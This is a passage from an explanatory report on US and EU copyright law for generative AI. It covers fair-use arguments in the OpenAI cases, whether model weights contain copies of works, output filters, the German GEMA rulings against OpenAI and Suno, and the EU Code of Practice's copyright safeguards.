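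The report also treats retrieval-augmented generation as harder to defend than training. A system that fetches a news article and outputs a shortened version may replace a visit to the publisher's site. The Office considered this use less likely to be transformative, the courts' term for copying that serves a new purpose.

The report doesn't bind judges, and parts of it are contested. Lemley and Cooper say the market dilution theory it endorses is inconsistent with existing case law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic in the two San Francisco cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

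### The arguments before Judge Stein

The OpenAI cases may produce the next major ruling. The authors, the news publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked for summary judgment in September 2026. Hendrix reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and experts on November 6. By late November, the parties in the authors' case had filed their last briefs, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026)). The court had not ruled on fair use by early December.

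OpenAI cites its safeguards, including the Bloom filter, in its fair-use defense as evidence that it trains models to write new text. If training were meant to reproduce books, it would make little sense to spend money on preventing that.

The plaintiffs' main arguments would survive even if the filter worked perfectly. According to PayAuthors, the news publishers make these points:

- Training on articles and using them to answer questions both serve the articles' original purpose, which is to deliver news to readers.
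- The defendants had no good reason to copy the articles, since their own experts admit that the models did not need news content to learn general patterns.
- The defendants copied the articles whole.
- The defendants have to prove that they did not harm the market.

The authors' motion asks the court to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books and copying them to train AI, according to the Authors Guild (2026). A filter that ChatGPT runs today can't change how OpenAI got its copies of books in 2018 and 2019.

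Outside experts disagree about how much a model's outputs should count in deciding whether its training is transformative. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should judge this by the outputs "under realistic conditions". Under that approach, the few dozen copied passages in ordinary conversations matter more than what an expert can extract with millions of prompts, and a working filter is strong evidence for the developer. Other scholars, according to Lawfare, emphasize that developers train models to imitate and compete with the works, whereas Google built its book search to help people find them.

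The US government has also backed OpenAI and Microsoft's fair use defense. It told Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. If Judge Stein agreed, OpenAI would need a filter that compares each answer with the pages ChatGPT has just fetched.

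### Whether the model itself contains a copy

So far, the possible infringing copies have been the training data and the output. The model's weights might be a third kind. If they contain a copy of a novel, making the model infringes copyright unless a defense applies, even if no user ever asks for the novel.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a practical approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed stably enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it. The form of storage doesn't matter, so a compressed photograph is a copy even though the file doesn't look like a picture and has lost some detail. But the information has to be there in a usable order. Microsoft Word contains every letter used in *Hamlet* but doesn't contain a copy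 of the play, because a user would have to type the whole text to produce it.

Language models fall between these examples, and the answer depends on the work:

- **Easy to extract.** Llama 3.1 70B gives passages throughout the first Harry Potter novel a probability above 95 percent, and a short prompt brings out the book every time. A court would probably say that the model contains a copy.
- **Impossible to extract.** Tens of thousands of attempts produce no significant part of *Sandman Slim*. The model was trained on the book but, as far as anyone can tell, holds no copy of it.
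- **Possible with great effort.** Some passages appear about once in 1,000 attempts. If the model stored that one output, it would seem to store the other 999 as well, and by the same logic more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper therefore think that the model probably holds only the ingredients for a copy.

They present this conclusion as tentative and find the last group the hardest. The one memorized output in 1,000 may be 100,000 times more probable than any of the others, and a search for the most probable sequence may return it on every run. Better extraction methods could move a work from one group to another without any change to the model.

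The Copyright Office takes the broader view that weights can infringe if the model has memorized a substantial amount of protected expression, whether or not that expression is easy to extract. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no cases for this. Some other scholars think copyright law should ignore anything inside a model that nobody sees. Lemley and Cooper like that idea as policy but doubt that current US law allows it.

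#### What a filter outside the model changes

A filter doesn't alter a model's weights, so if the model contains a copy of a novel, the copy remains. According to Lemley and Cooper, the filter could still matter in two ways.

First, a court might treat the copy as *de minimis*. Courts have excused films that briefly show an entire artwork in the background, because viewers would hardly notice it. A copy that users can't get out of ChatGPT is even harder to notice. But no court has yet applied the rule to a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study finding that *de minimis* defenses usually fail.

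Second, the copy in the weights might be fair use for the same reasons as training. If the model never outputs that copy as text, the copy only influences the wording of new text.

Both arguments depend on how well the filter works. Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages of copyrighted books from commercial systems despite their safeguards.

The arguments also favor closed systems over open ones. The same weights could be harmless on a company's servers behind a filter but infringing as a public download, where every download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for this difference. They would prefer a rule based only on whether a model generates infringing output. Under that rule, a good filter would directly reduce a developer's liability.

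A filter can also provide evidence against its owner. OpenAI's index of passages prone to regurgitation helps stop copying, but it could also help a plaintiff show what the model has memorized. This may be one reason the news publishers fought so hard for details of Project Giraffe.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that a language model can contain copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favor and awarded an injunction, damages, and information about OpenAI's use of the lyrics (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). It rejected a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the writers' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

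The court found infringement both in the model, which had memorized the lyrics, and in the answers, which reproduced large parts of them. The EU's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because the court held that it covers analyzing works but not storing them in a model in recoverable form. Small errors in the output did not prevent infringement either, because the original parts of the lyrics were still recognizable, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

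OpenAI also failed to shift responsibility to the people who typed the prompts. The prompts were simple, and OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run them. Under the ruling, this defense is more plausible when a user works hard to get around a filter.

A filter could stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics, and Conventus Law lists filters among the measures OpenAI might need to comply. But the court also treated the memorized lyrics in the model as copies, and a filter would not remove those. To address those copies, OpenAI would probably need a new model or a license. Lemley and Cooper's test might well lead to the same result, since simple prompts extracted the lyrics.

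The judgment isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could reach the European Court of Justice, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Lemley and Cooper's 2026 article also describes it as under appeal.

In July 2026 the same regional court extended its reasoning to music. It ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose AI generates songs, and ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema* (2026)). The court compared memorization to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work with some loss of detail (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026)). An English court had reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in November 2025, on different evidence.

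### The EU's Code of Practice

European regulators have made output safeguards part of their guidance for AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused.

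In one measure of the copyright chapter, signatories promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to warn against them in the documentation. The measure applies whether a company builds its own chatbot or supplies the model to other businesses.

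A signatory could rely on refusal training, an output filter or both, because the code doesn't require a filter. It also sets no match length or error rate. The code refers to infringing reproduction, which leaves room for lawful quotations and public-domain text.

The measure covers only training content. It doesn't apply when a chatbot copies an article it has just fetched, although ordinary copyright law still does. If a company releases a model's weights, the technical safeguards have to be in the model itself. Signing the code doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. A songwriter whose lyrics get past a signatory's filter can still sue, and the court will decide whether the output infringes under national and EU copyright law.
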